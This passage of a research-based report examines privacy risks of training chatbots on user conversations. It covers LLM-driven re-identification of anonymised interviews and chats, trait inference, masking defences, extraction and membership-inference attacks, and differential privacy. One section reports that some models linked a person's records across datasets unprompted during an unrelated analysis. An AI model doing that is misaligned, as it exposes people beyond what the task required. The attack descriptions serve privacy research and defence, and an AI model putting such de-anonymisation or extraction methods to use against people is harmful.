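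### What the theorem does not prove about language models

Feldman's theorem is about memorising labels, not text. A model could learn the right answer to an unusual medical question without retaining the patient's town, age or wording, so the theorem doesn't settle whether a good chatbot must be able to recite anyone's messages. Feldman cites later work in which, for some kinds of data, near-best accuracy required memorising information about whole examples.

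Chatbots also differ from the classifiers in the proof because they write long replies, and many different replies can be acceptable. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes it as unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets. But memorisation could have wider benefits than Feldman's theorem covers. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that it can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. A deaf patient with a rare disease might be such a case.

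The assumption that a model can't work out rare labels from other data looks weakest for large language models. A model trained on medical journals may know a lot about Fabry disease without having seen any patient's chats. The assumption is more plausible for things that few people have written down, such as the abbreviations that a teenager who cannot speak uses on a communication device.

The theorem also does not require the examples to come from ordinary users' logs. A developer could recruit adult patients as volunteers or ask clinicians to write realistic cases. Several volunteers with the same condition would give the model more than one example to learn from, so strong differential privacy would reduce its accuracy less. Recruiting several would be much harder for a disease with only a handful of living patients.

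## Experiments that identify or profile people from anonymised conversations

In 2026 several research teams tested whether language models could work out who had written de-identified text. Researchers call this re-identification, which means linking a de-identified record to a named person or to that person's other records. The best systems named almost half of the people in a test set built from public profiles, but a search of 1,250 real interviews found probable names for only 3.4%. A few of the experiments used patients' medical records, but none used children's conversations.

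### Naming people from real interviews

Four of the teams used the same 1,250 interviews, published by Anthropic in December 2025, in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they use AI at work. The participants were 125 scientists, 125 people in creative jobs and 1,000 people from the general workforce. Anthropic had removed some identifying details. The interviews resemble chatbot logs more closely than most research data do, because an AI system asked the questions and its follow-ups drew out more detail.

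Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned a published work, and used a language model with web search to look for each work. Li checked the results by hand and accepted six matches. Some of the works were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author, whereas a paper with several authors only narrows the search to a team. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

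Some participants had criticised colleagues, admitted doubts about their own skills, or described uses of AI that a journal or employer might forbid. Li reported the problem to Anthropic the day after the release. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the AI interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that their answers would not be attributed to them.

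Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 of the scientists, all of whom had talked about their past research. Their system named 11 people and gave no name for the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and two wrong, because those two people's public profiles contradicted the transcripts. Precision, the share of guesses that were correct, was therefore 82%, and recall, the share of all targets correctly identified, was 27%.

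Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, also named six scientists, but could not tell whether they were the same six Li had named. In one case, the interviewee had described a philosophy of research in nearly the same words as a public profile.

Li and Lermen's team each chose interviews that looked easy to match. Li matched about 5% of all 125 scientists, and Lermen's team about 7%.

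Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, searched all 1,250 interviews. Their model confidently named someone for 72 of them, but only 42 of those names appeared in at least three of four runs when they repeated the search. Another form of search added one more, for a total of 43 people, or 3.4%. The rate was higher among scientists than in the other two groups.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check these names against a list of participants. A model could also name the same wrong person four times, so some of the 43 may be mistakes. But Wen and Li mainly used GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, and a stronger one might have found more people.

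### Tests with known identities

To measure accuracy properly, researchers have to start with people whose names they already know. Lermen and colleagues collected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their profiles on LinkedIn, a professional networking site. A language model summarised each person's posts, and the team removed names, usernames and other details that would allow a direct search. Their system then named 226 people correctly, a recall of 67%, and 25 wrongly, which gives a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. On two smaller sets of users from Reddit, another discussion site, recall was 25 to 52%.

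These users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they had little reason to be careful about what they posted. Lermen and colleagues also left in the names of institutions and of people the users knew, which many redaction tools would remove. They acknowledge that the edited profiles were much easier to identify than most anonymous accounts would be.

Wen and Li based their test on 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to web pages about themselves. For each person, a language model wrote an invented interview using facts from those pages, and reviewers removed the names. Thirty human judges could not tell these interviews from Anthropic's real ones. Wen and Li then tried 15 combinations of model and settings, and the best five each identified between 47 and 48% of the people.

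An answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the model's list of candidates, so the 48% somewhat overstates accuracy. But the stronger models' confidence was a useful guide to which of their guesses were right. Among the names that the six strongest gave with high confidence, 89 to 97% were correct.

The design makes identification easier, because the personal facts in the interviews came from public web pages. Real people mention many things that aren't on any web page. Wen and Li warn against treating their figures as the risk for the general population, and the 3.4% from the real interviews is probably a better guide to the risk for ordinary professionals.

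Without web search, three models still named 15 to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training. All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so no company can monitor how people use them.

### Naming and linking chatbot users

Ko and colleagues also tested real ChatGPT conversations. They took 1,916 from their own internal group and used a language model to pick out 30 that contained private information, leaving out those that were mostly about programming or grammar. They masked names, email addresses and file paths, then gave the 30 conversations to a model with web search. The model correctly named one person, but most of the other conversations only narrowed the search to a broad group of people.

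The chats identified this person only through a combination of details: an approximate location, an employer or institution, a research topic, hints about publications, and events that matched a public career history. The researchers could confirm the name because no more than 12 people could have written the chats. One identification among at most 12 people is too small a sample to give a general rate, and a researcher with publications is easier to find than most ChatGPT users.

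The same team found that a model may identify people without being asked to. They gave models two small tables of invented records, with exactly one person appearing in both, and asked an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the person's two records in 70 to 80% of the tests, and GPT-5 in 0 to 25%. Telling the models to protect privacy cut the averages to 7% and zero respectively. An analyst at an AI company who asked a model to compare chat logs with customer records could therefore identify someone by accident.

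An attacker can also link a person's chats to one another without learning a name. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI company could work out which of its known users had written an anonymous chat. They used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and SWE-Chat, a much smaller collection of programmers' conversations with coding assistants. They treated the newest quarter of each collection as anonymous and compared its text with older chats from known users.

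The attack correctly linked at least one chat for up to about 10% of the known WildChat users and for 50 to 75% of the known programmers, though there were only about 30 programmers. Random guessing would have done so for at most 1% of the WildChat users and 5% of the programmers. WildChat has no accounts, so the researchers treated chats from the same internet address and browser as coming from one user. That probably split some people into several users and made them harder to link.

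These results were measured at a false acceptance rate of 10%, meaning the attack also wrongly matched one in ten people who were not known users. Suppose 1,000 known users and 1,000 newcomers write anonymous chats. At the WildChat rates, the attack would correctly link about 100 known users and wrongly link about 100 newcomers, so at most half of its matches would be correct. Such matches might be good enough for targeting advertisements, but they would be weak evidence about any one person.

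The programmers were probably easier to link because they had written about four times as many conversations each and may have kept returning to the same projects. Someone with a chronic illness may also ask about the same symptoms and drugs for months, and so could be easier to link than the typical WildChat user, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Pham and colleagues also sorted anonymous chats into groups by author, without using any known accounts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping, their methods scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for naive methods. So even if a company deleted the codes that link each user's chats, someone with the text could partly rebuild the histories. Zhang and Zhang (2026) report a similar result for anonymous reviews in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*. Their system found texts by the same author among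 tens of thousands of candidates with accuracy well above chance.

### Guessing personal traits

Even without a name, a chat history can reveal traits that the user never stated. The largest test of this is *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. Zaman and Garimella studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 adults in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who donated their histories and reported their age group, gender and country. The researchers could therefore check every guess about these traits.

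Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages before removing anything. Roughly 5% of those personal messages were about a physical or mental health condition, and another 12% were about mood, personality or state of mind. The typical user revealed something personal within the first 14% of their history.

After the researchers removed messages in which people described themselves, a language model could still infer most users' country and gender. For age group it scored only 0.51 out of 1, barely better than the 0.48 of a simpler statistical model. For most of the users whose country or gender it inferred correctly, the model needed only the first 5 to 10% of their message history.

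The result for country may overstate the danger. Brazilians often write in Portuguese, which is a strong clue in a study of four countries. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researchers removed place names from the text used for this test or only counted them. Any that remained would have made the country much easier to guess.

The model correctly identified the gender of 89% of the men but only 50% of the women. It placed all 59 people aged 45 or over in a younger group or gave no usable answer, and it recognised only 53% of the Pakistanis as Pakistani. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring assumptions: that people who discuss technical topics are men, people with technical skill are Westerners, people fluent in English are Americans, and people with modern interests are young. A model's stated reasons don't always match what drove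 its answer, but the errors fit these assumptions.

A wrong guess may hide someone from an attacker, but it can also deprive them of protection. A company using a model like this to find older users who might need extra care would miss those who write about modern technology. The study used Llama 3.3, an older open-weight model, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

In Zaman and Garimella's study, the model scored 0.78 for education, 0.71 for religion, 0.56 for income and 0.52 for voting preference in a group of 212 Indian participants. They did not test whether it could infer an illness or disability. Inference may matter less for illness, because people who want medical advice usually have to say what is wrong with them.

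### Masking, rewriting and false details

Wen and Li compared several defences on 143 of their invented interviews. They chose only interviews that at least one model had already solved, so the starting accuracy is higher than the 48% in the main test. The table gives the average for 12 combinations of model and settings.

| Treatment | Share of people correctly named |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Masking names and places with standard software | 62% |
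| Masking, then paraphrasing | 46% |
| Removing passages that a specially trained model marks as identifying | 35% |
| Replacing personal details with false ones | 34% |
| Instructing the attacking model to protect privacy | 22% |

Standard masking helped least because it covers only particular kinds of words, such as names and places. A job description, a project and a span of years can together identify someone without any such words. After masking, at least one model could still name the person in 85% of the interviews.

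False details worked much better, but at least one model still succeeded on 99 of the 143 interviews. Some models detected that a false detail contradicted the others and treated it as a transcription error. Replacing details can also ruin the data. If a tool changed the bus driver's Fabry disease to another illness, advice about stopping his infusions would no longer make sense, and a chatbot trained on the exchange could learn something dangerous.

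A false detail can also lead a model to identify an unrelated person. When the search results included the right person but the model did not choose them, it named a specific wrong person in 82% of cases. That person could then be linked to someone else's account of addiction or abuse.

The instruction to protect privacy gave the lowest figure in the table, but only someone who wanted to protect the writer would include it. It also worked unevenly. In 37% of cases where a model withheld the name, it had already appeared in the model's search results, and many of the answers still described the person's job and institution.

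Rewriting the conversations did even less to stop the linking attack. Pham and colleagues tried one tool that changes writing style and another that replaces identifying details and removes quirks such as emoji and catchphrases. Neither meaningfully reduced the share of users the attack could link. This is partly because the test counted a user as linked if the attack succeeded on any one of their chats, so a defence had to work on all of them. The tools also leave the subject of a conversation unchanged, which is much of what the attack compares.

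The researchers also tested a method that replaces words at random under a form of differential privacy, with an ε of 100 for each word, which guarantees almost no privacy. The attack could still link roughly 40 to 50% of the programmers, even though the text had become unintelligible. A language model graded 53% of the rewritten chats as unusable.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a more selective approach. A language model identifies the main topic of an interview, then keeps the details that matter to that topic and makes the others vaguer. This suits an interview about AI at work, where the speaker's town or employer may not matter much. It works less well for patients, because their chats are often mainly about their illness, which may also be what identifies them.

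### Studies of patients' records

Medical notes provide the closest evidence on how well de-identification protects patients, but they differ from chatbot conversations because clinicians write them and follow professional conventions.

Under the US Safe Harbor rule, hospitals can treat a note as de-identified once they have removed a fixed list of details. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, argue that the rule was designed for tables and does not account for what the rest of a note reveals. The researchers tested 222,949 de-identified notes from 170,283 patients, and their models could predict six traits, including sex, neighbourhood and type of insurance, according to Censinet, a company that sells risk-management software to hospitals.

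*The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, 2026) is more reassuring. It describes a study by Maier and colleagues in Erlangen and London that used 15 programs to detect identifying details in clinical text, and measured detection, usefulness and re-identification on the same documents. Maier concludes that with enough detectors working together, pseudonymising such text "has become very safe". This does not necessarily contradict Jiang and colleagues, because several detectors can catch a name that one would miss, but the remaining text may still show that the patient is a woman from a poor district.

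For patients, the more likely danger may be recognition by someone who already knows them. *Anonpsy* (2026) is unusual in addressing this. It describes a system, also called Anonpsy, that rewrites psychiatric case histories while keeping their clinical structure. Human raters scored the rewritten histories for re-identification risk from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant that a knowledgeable insider could plausibly recognise the patient. Across 50 ratings, Anonpsy's versions averaged 1.5. Versions that a language model had simply rewritten averaged 2.8, with a median of 3.

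So a nurse or a relative could still recognise a patient from a fluent rewrite that contains no names. But these scores are the raters' opinions, and the published results do not include a test in which people who knew the patients tried to recognise them.

### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the difference comes from how much information about each person is on the public web. Professors were the easiest to identify in Wen and Li's test, where the models confidently and correctly named 51% of them on average, compared with 6% of actors. A professor's university, research field and publications are all online and together identify one person, whereas an actor shares each film credit with a large cast. The models' main difficulty was finding a page about the person. Once the right person appeared in the search results, the models named them 91% of the time.

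Identifying people also gets harder as the number of candidates grows, but only gradually. Lermen and colleagues matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts from which they had removed direct identifiers. Their system found 68% of the correct accounts at 90% precision when there were 1,000 candidates, and 55% when there were 89,000. They estimate that it would find about 45% among a million, but this extrapolates well beyond their data.

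The amount a person has written had a larger effect in another of their experiments, in which they divided Reddit users' posts about films into two sets and tried to match them. At 90% precision, recall was 3% for users who had mentioned only one film in both sets and 48% for those with ten or more in common. A single question to a chatbot is therefore much safer than a history of several hundred, unless the question is very unusual.

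Most of these tests also assume that each person has a match to find, but a real attacker may search for people who have no public profile. For a different Reddit test, Lermen and colleagues calculated that if only one user in 10,000 had a match, the attack would still find about 9% of the users who did, at 90% precision. The few people who are easy to find can therefore face a high risk even when the average rate is low.

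### Children and the people who know them

A young child usually has no publications, professional profile or long record of public posts, so a stranger with a search engine would probably fail to identify most children from their chats. Exceptions include a child whose parents have raised money online for her treatment, or whose illness has been in the local news. No published experiment seems to have measured how often children can be identified this way.

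Parents are easier to identify than their children. If a mother with a detailed LinkedIn profile asks a chatbot about her disabled son's seizures, an attacker who identifies her has also identified him. The experiments on professionals may therefore be more relevant to children whose parents write about them than to children who write to chatbots themselves.

A classmate or teacher doesn't need to search the web to recognise a child from a conversation. Suppose the 14-year-old girl from the earlier example mentions that she has a younger brother, asthma and separated parents. None of these facts is rare. If they apply independently to one child in three, one in ten and one in four, about 50 of the 6,000 14-year-olds in her city fit all three, and a stranger would have to choose among them. But in a class of 30 there is a 78% chance that she is the only one who fits, so a classmate who knew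 these facts would probably recognise her at once.

Ko and colleagues tested whether a model could pick out one Netflix customer from sets of 1,000 anonymous customers, using a few of that person's film ratings. They changed many of the ratings by one star and shifted the dates by up to three weeks, as a friend might misremember them. GPT-5 found the right customer 79% of the time from two ratings and 99% of the time from eight. An older statistical method succeeded 56 to 60% of the time with two ratings and almost 99% with eight. AI therefore helps most when the attacker knows little, and someone who knows a child well may not need it.

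An acquaintance would first have to get hold of the chat, for example through a leak, a public dataset or a job reviewing conversations. That is unlikely for any one child, but it could do more harm than identification by a stranger, who may have no interest in the child. A classmate could bully a teenager over what she wrote, and an abusive parent could learn that she had asked for help.

Children's risk may also rise with time. Li notes that more of the scientists could become identifiable as they publish the work they described. Similarly, a teenager who is hard to find today may have a detailed professional profile in ten years, while an old dataset still contains her chats. Lermen and colleagues linked the older and newer posts of about a third of their Reddit users at 99% precision, despite a one-year gap between the two sets. However, those users had written hundreds of comments, and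 teenagers' interests and writing probably change faster than adults'.

A company could test each chat for the risk of re-identification before using it. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a method for hospitals that want to release case summaries. A simulated attacker compares each summary with a database of possible patients and produces a shortlist that contains the right patient with a chosen level of confidence. If the shortlist has only three names, the hospital can withhold the summary or remove more details. Guidance from the privacy regulator in Ontario, Canada, uses a risk threshold of 0.09, or about one in 11.

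Whether a test identifies someone from a conversation depends on what is in the database used for comparison. A hospital knows who its patients are, but a chatbot company doesn't know what a girl's classmates know about her. Even if her chat matched no public profile on the web, those classmates could still recognise her from it.

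## Experiments on what trained models reveal, and on training with privacy guarantees

A classmate who wants to read a girl's chats normally needs access to the company's stored logs. Training a model on those logs also lets anyone who can use the model try to make it repeat them. The model usually exposes less than a leaked log, which would contain everything the girl typed, because it tends to retain only fragments of its training data. But a company can limit who reads its logs, while the model may be open to millions of people, and deleting the logs doesn't remove what the model has memorised.

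Researchers use two main kinds of attack to test what models reveal. Extraction recovers text from the training data. Membership inference only shows whether a particular text or person's data was in the training data, but that can be harmful too. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of people with a rare disease, anyone who learned that a man's records were in the training data would also learn his diagnosis.

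### Extracting text from chatbots

In 2021 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They had the model generate many passages, then used membership inference to pick out those it had probably copied from its training data. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the attack recovered hundreds of exact passages, some rare and sensitive. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extended this kind of attack to commercial models in 2023.

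Chatbots rarely reproduce their training data under standard attacks, but *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes other methods that can extract it. In one experiment, researchers used OpenAI's public interface to fine-tune ChatGPT, which means training it further on a small set of examples. The fine-tuned model then reproduced parts of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training.

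Models memorise text more readily the more often it occurs in their training data. A newspaper article may appear on many websites, but most chats occur only once. Companies also tend to use chats in the later stages of training, so experiments on those stages are a better guide to the risk.

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) recovered alignment data without knowing anything about it in advance. They used OLMo 2, a model whose training data is public, and prompted it with little more than the formatting marker that opens a user's turn in a chat. Developers normally introduce this marker in the later stages of training, so the model tended to continue with questions and answers like those it had seen in those stages. Few outputs matched the real data word for word, but many had nearly the same meaning, such as a maths problem with the same question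 and working but different multiple-choice options. The team estimates that comparing only the wording would understate the leakage at least tenfold.

If a model reproduces a chat with the wrong town and age, the result may be harmless, but it could still identify someone if it preserves an unusual illness and family history. The attack requires control over the raw formatting of a prompt, which users of closed chatbots such as ChatGPT don't normally have.

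The fine-tuning method also affects how much training data a model leaks. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, strongly resisted extraction even under looser definitions of memorisation.

### What feedback training leaves behind

Training on ratings seems to carry less risk than training on examples to imitate. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) found that a model was unlikely to have memorised the data used to train its reward model, the separate model that scores replies. The risk was higher when developers skipped the reward model and trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The experiments covered only code, but if the same holds for conversations, using the bus driver's thumbs-down to train a reward model would be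 safer than using it in direct training.

Detecting that a company trained on a prompt is easier than recovering the prompt's text. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, studied a method in which software checks a model's answers and training reinforces the correct ones. Their test compared each model's behaviour on a prompt before and after this training. It ranked a random training prompt above a random unused one about 80% of the time (an AUROC of about 0.8), where guessing would achieve 50%. Older tests check how predictable a known answer has become, but this training never pushes the model towards that exact answer. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) found that the training left little signal for those tests.

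Later training can also bring out data that a model has memorised. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, asked three chat models for the work email addresses of 200 employees of Enron, a company whose internal emails are public. They excluded addresses that anyone could guess from the person's name. They then trained the models on factual questions that contained no personal information, and asked again. The share of addresses recovered within ten attempts rose from 15.5% to 37% for DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, and from 0.5% to 5% for the smallest. The models produced none of the 100 invented addresses used as a control.

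A company that tests a model right after training it on chats could therefore miss leaks that appear after later, unrelated training. But Enron's emails have been online for years, and the models may have been trained on each address many times. A model would probably retain much less of a chat used once.

### Detecting that a person's data helped train a model

An attacker may not have any of the text that a company used, but may have other things the same person wrote. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, showed that this can be enough. The attacker measures how probable the person's other texts are according to the fine-tuned model, and compares this with a similar model that has not trained on the person's data:

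> score = average of log(probability under the fine-tuned model ÷ probability under the comparison model)

A high score suggests that the person's data was in the training set. For an idealised model, Kandpal and colleagues proved that the expected score T lies within these limits:

> log α + KL < T ≤ α × χ²

Here α is the person's share of the training data, and KL and χ² are two measures of how much their writing differs from everyone else's. Someone who contributed little and writes like other people is therefore hard to detect, but detection gets easier the more they contributed or the more distinctive their writing is.

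The experiments fit this pattern. The attack's AUROC was 0.88 for a model fine-tuned on emails from a small group of Enron staff, but only 0.56 for one fine-tuned on comments from thousands of Reddit users. When the researchers added the same phrase of ten tokens (words or parts of words) to all of a Reddit user's comments, the score rose to 0.65. People who describe their condition in the same words at the start of every chat, or who use stored phrases on a communication device, might be easier to detect for the same reason, though the study did not test either group.

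These models were small, with at most 1.3 billion weights. The attack also needs the probabilities that a model assigns to words, which consumer chatbots don't normally show.

### Models trained on patient records

In experiments, models trained on health records have reproduced anything from large amounts of their training data to almost none of it, partly because some were trained on doctors' notes and others only on codes for diagnoses, drugs and medical tests.

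Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned models on 10,000 records of hospital inpatients at Yale without removing identifying details. Given the start of each record, one model reproduced 3,192 protected details, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names. When the researchers read 200 outputs that overlapped with the originals, they found 30 more protected details that their detection software had missed, and 98 other sensitive items, such as histories of drug use and family relationships. Software used to mask records before training might miss the same kinds of information.

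Fine-tuning raised the model's diagnostic accuracy from 48.6% to 54.8%. In a second model, copying increased sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, but accuracy kept improving until the seventh. A developer who stopped early enough to avoid most of the copying would have given up some accuracy.

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested attackers who did not already have the start of a patient's record. They trained a model on 378,035 notes from 26,948 family-practice patients, all with at least one sensitive diagnosis. When the prompt contained only public facts such as age, job and marital status, an average of 4.8% of each output matched the patient's notes. But when it contained the patient's name, date of birth, doctor, practice and last appointment date, 96% of outputs contained exact passages from the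 notes. Someone in the patient's household could get these details from an appointment reminder.

With the appointment details, the model's outputs also revealed whether a patient had had an abortion (AUROC 0.91) or had HIV (0.82). To separate memorisation from guesswork, the researchers repeated the test on similar patients whose notes they had not used in training. The average AUROC for six sensitive diagnoses was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data, but there was no difference when the test used only public facts.

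Outputs that indicated an abortion were right 98% of the time, but the researchers had chosen the test group so that about half the patients had had one. In the full training data the share was 7.8%, so at the same error rates about 80% of such outputs would be right.

Ronaghi and colleagues left names in the notes and did not train the model to behave as a chatbot, so their results may overstate the risk from a chatbot trained on redacted notes. About 36% of the matching text was standard wording, such as lists of normal findings. However, doctors also copy personal passages from one note to the next, which probably increased memorisation. A chronically ill person who pastes the same medical history into every chat would create similar repetition.

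Models trained on coded records revealed much less. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, attached a random letter, A or B, to the records of 228,508 patients. The letter was unrelated to the patient's health, so a model could predict it only by memorising it. Given the rest of a patient's record, their model predicted the letter with an AUROC of 0.549, barely better than guessing. The score was 1 when they deliberately overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, which shows that the test can detect strong memorisation.

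Results for rare diagnoses were not much different. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) prompted another model trained on coded medical records with patients' ages, together with diagnoses or procedures that appeared only once in the data. They found two worrying cases, but in both the rare code, such as dependence on sedatives, strongly implied the sensitive diagnosis, so the model may not have memorised anything about those patients.

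Chats are more like doctors' notes than codes, because chats and notes are both free text that can contain names, dates and repeated stories. The notes are therefore probably the better guide to chats, at least for people with long chat histories. The table shows what each attack requires.

| Study | What the attacker must know about the target | What access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Barbero and colleagues | Nothing | Control over the raw prompt format |
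| Ronaghi and colleagues | Name, date of birth and appointment details | Ability to send prompts |
| Li, Qian and colleagues | The start of the person's record | Ability to send prompts |
| Kandpal and colleagues | Some of the person's other writing | Word probabilities and a comparison model |
| Liu and colleagues | The exact prompt | The model's weights and an earlier version |

### Removing repeats and limiting each person's share

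Models memorise repeated text more readily, so developers often remove duplicates before training. In Kandpal and colleagues' experiment on news articles, which treated each news site as a user, removing duplicates reduced the attack's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.59. The attack still worked well on the Enron emails, which contained no duplicates.

Near-duplicates are harder to remove than exact copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, planted artificial passages, and altered copies of them, in four models' training data. A copy with 10% of its tokens replaced added at least 60% as much to memorisation as an exact copy. One original and ten such copies would therefore have about the same effect as seven exact copies. Masking names in a pasted medical history would leave most of its words unchanged, so the model could still memorise the rest. Shared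 wording affected memorisation much more than shared meaning did, which suggests retelling a story in new words is less risky.

A company can also limit how much data it takes from each user. When Kandpal and colleagues reduced the number of documents from each artificial test user from 100 to five, the AUROC fell from 0.77 to almost 0.5. That works for a company with millions of users, but if only a few of them have a particular disease, the limit would discard much of the company's data about that disease.

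### Training with differential privacy

Developers usually apply differential privacy with a method called DP-SGD. At each step of training, software calculates how each example would change the model's weights and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then sums the changes and adds random noise to the total.

Kandpal and colleagues tried differential privacy on the Enron emails, with an ε of 2 for each email. The attack's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.65, but the protection did not help the most exposed users. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of non-participants, the attack detected 8.8% of participants, compared with 4.4% without the protection. The dataset has so few users that this difference is probably about three people, so the protection may not have made matters worse. Training took 24 hours instead of 1.5, and the private model was clearly worse at predicting text.

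*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion weights that Google trained entirely with differential privacy, with an ε of at most 2 and an additional allowance, δ, of about one in nine billion. The researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it reproduced the next 50. They detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had shown some.

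VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is perhaps 700 or 800 words. A long document spans several sequences, and the training data contained up to seven copies of some documents. With an ε of 2, one sequence can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 7. For seven copies, the combined ε is 14 and the factor is about 1.2 million. A short chat might fit within one sequence, but a patient's chats over a year would not.

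Accuracy fell by a large amount. The table gives scores in per cent. The last row comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which measured the factual accuracy of the models' writing about science.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, not private | GPT-2, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
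| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Factual accuracy on science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Gemma 3 is also a newer design than VaultGemma, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. Google's researchers compare VaultGemma to non-private models from about five years earlier. The loss of factual accuracy would be especially serious in a medical chatbot.

A company that wanted to protect only its users' chats could train a model on public text without differential privacy, then fine-tune it on the chats with differential privacy, which would give the chats a privacy guarantee. Google's researchers warn that calling such a model private gives a false sense of security, because the original training data remains exposed.

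To protect a person and not just one chat, the developer has to change how the training method treats each user's data. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of doing this. The first caps the number of examples from each user and adds more noise. The second combines a user's examples and limits their joint effect on the weights. Both give every user the same guarantee, however much they write.

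Researchers have also adapted differential privacy to reinforcement learning. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a method that protects each training prompt, so its guarantee is also weaker for someone who contributes many prompts. According to the paper, when developers use differential privacy to train a reward model on users' preferences, the guarantee for those preferences extends to the chatbot trained with that reward model.

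### Who loses most accuracy under private training

DP-SGD can harm small groups more than large ones. Suppose each of 1,000 typical patients would push a model's weights by 1 unit towards better answers for people like them, while each of ten unusual patients would push by 10 because the model handles their cases badly. If DP-SGD limits each patient's push to 1 unit, the typical group's total stays at 1,000 but the unusual group's falls from 100 to 10. Random noise of about 10 units would then hardly affect the typical group's total but could cancel the unusual group's.

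Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found this effect in several kinds of model. One model, which classified people's gender from photographs, was already less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and private training widened the gap. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute the effect to both the limit on individual changes and the noise. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) traces it more specifically to how the limit alters the direction of the combined change.

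*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports a similar result for a model trained to recognise handwritten digits on few examples of the digit 8. Private training reduced accuracy by 68 percentage points for the 8s and by 7 points for the other digits.

In the same study, however, the minority group did not lose more accuracy than the majority on two other datasets, Adult and Dutch. The effect therefore depends on the model, the privacy method and the complexity of each group's data, as well as on group size. A group of disabled people with very different ways of communicating might lose much more accuracy than a small group whose cases are simple.

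*SoK: Taming the Triangle*, a 2023 review of research on fairness and privacy, cites experiments on classifying X-rays and predicting patients' deaths in which training with privacy guarantees also reduced accuracy more for small groups and unusual cases. It cites evidence that this disparity can appear even when groups differ only slightly in size and the privacy guarantee is weak.

The review reports a smaller gap with PATE, a method that divides the data among many models and adds noise to their combined votes. The result depended on choosing a suitable number of models. Developers can also raise the limit on individual changes so that unusual patients keep more influence, but they must then add more noise to maintain the same ε.

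Recruiting more volunteers from the small group would help here too. In the example above, 100 unusual patients would give a total of 100 units, well above the noise.

These experiments used models that sort images or records into categories. No published test seems to have measured whether private training makes a chatbot worse for children or disabled people than for other users. Without private training, differences in memorisation could also leave some minorities more exposed. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* cites evidence that, among similar languages, models tend to memorise more from those with less training data.

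### Keeping chats on the user's device

Federated learning trains a model without collecting everyone's text in one place, where reviewers could read it or thieves could steal it. Each phone calculates how its owner's data would change the model and sends only that change to the company, which combines it with changes from other phones.

The combined model can still memorise text, because the changes come from people's messages. Developers therefore also need differential privacy. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues wrote that user-level methods existed for small models in federated learning but did not yet scale to large language models. Most chatbots also run on the company's servers, so the company receives every message anyway. Federated learning would protect the girl's chats much better if the chatbot ran on her phone, or if the company deleted each message after replying.

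### Training on synthetic conversations

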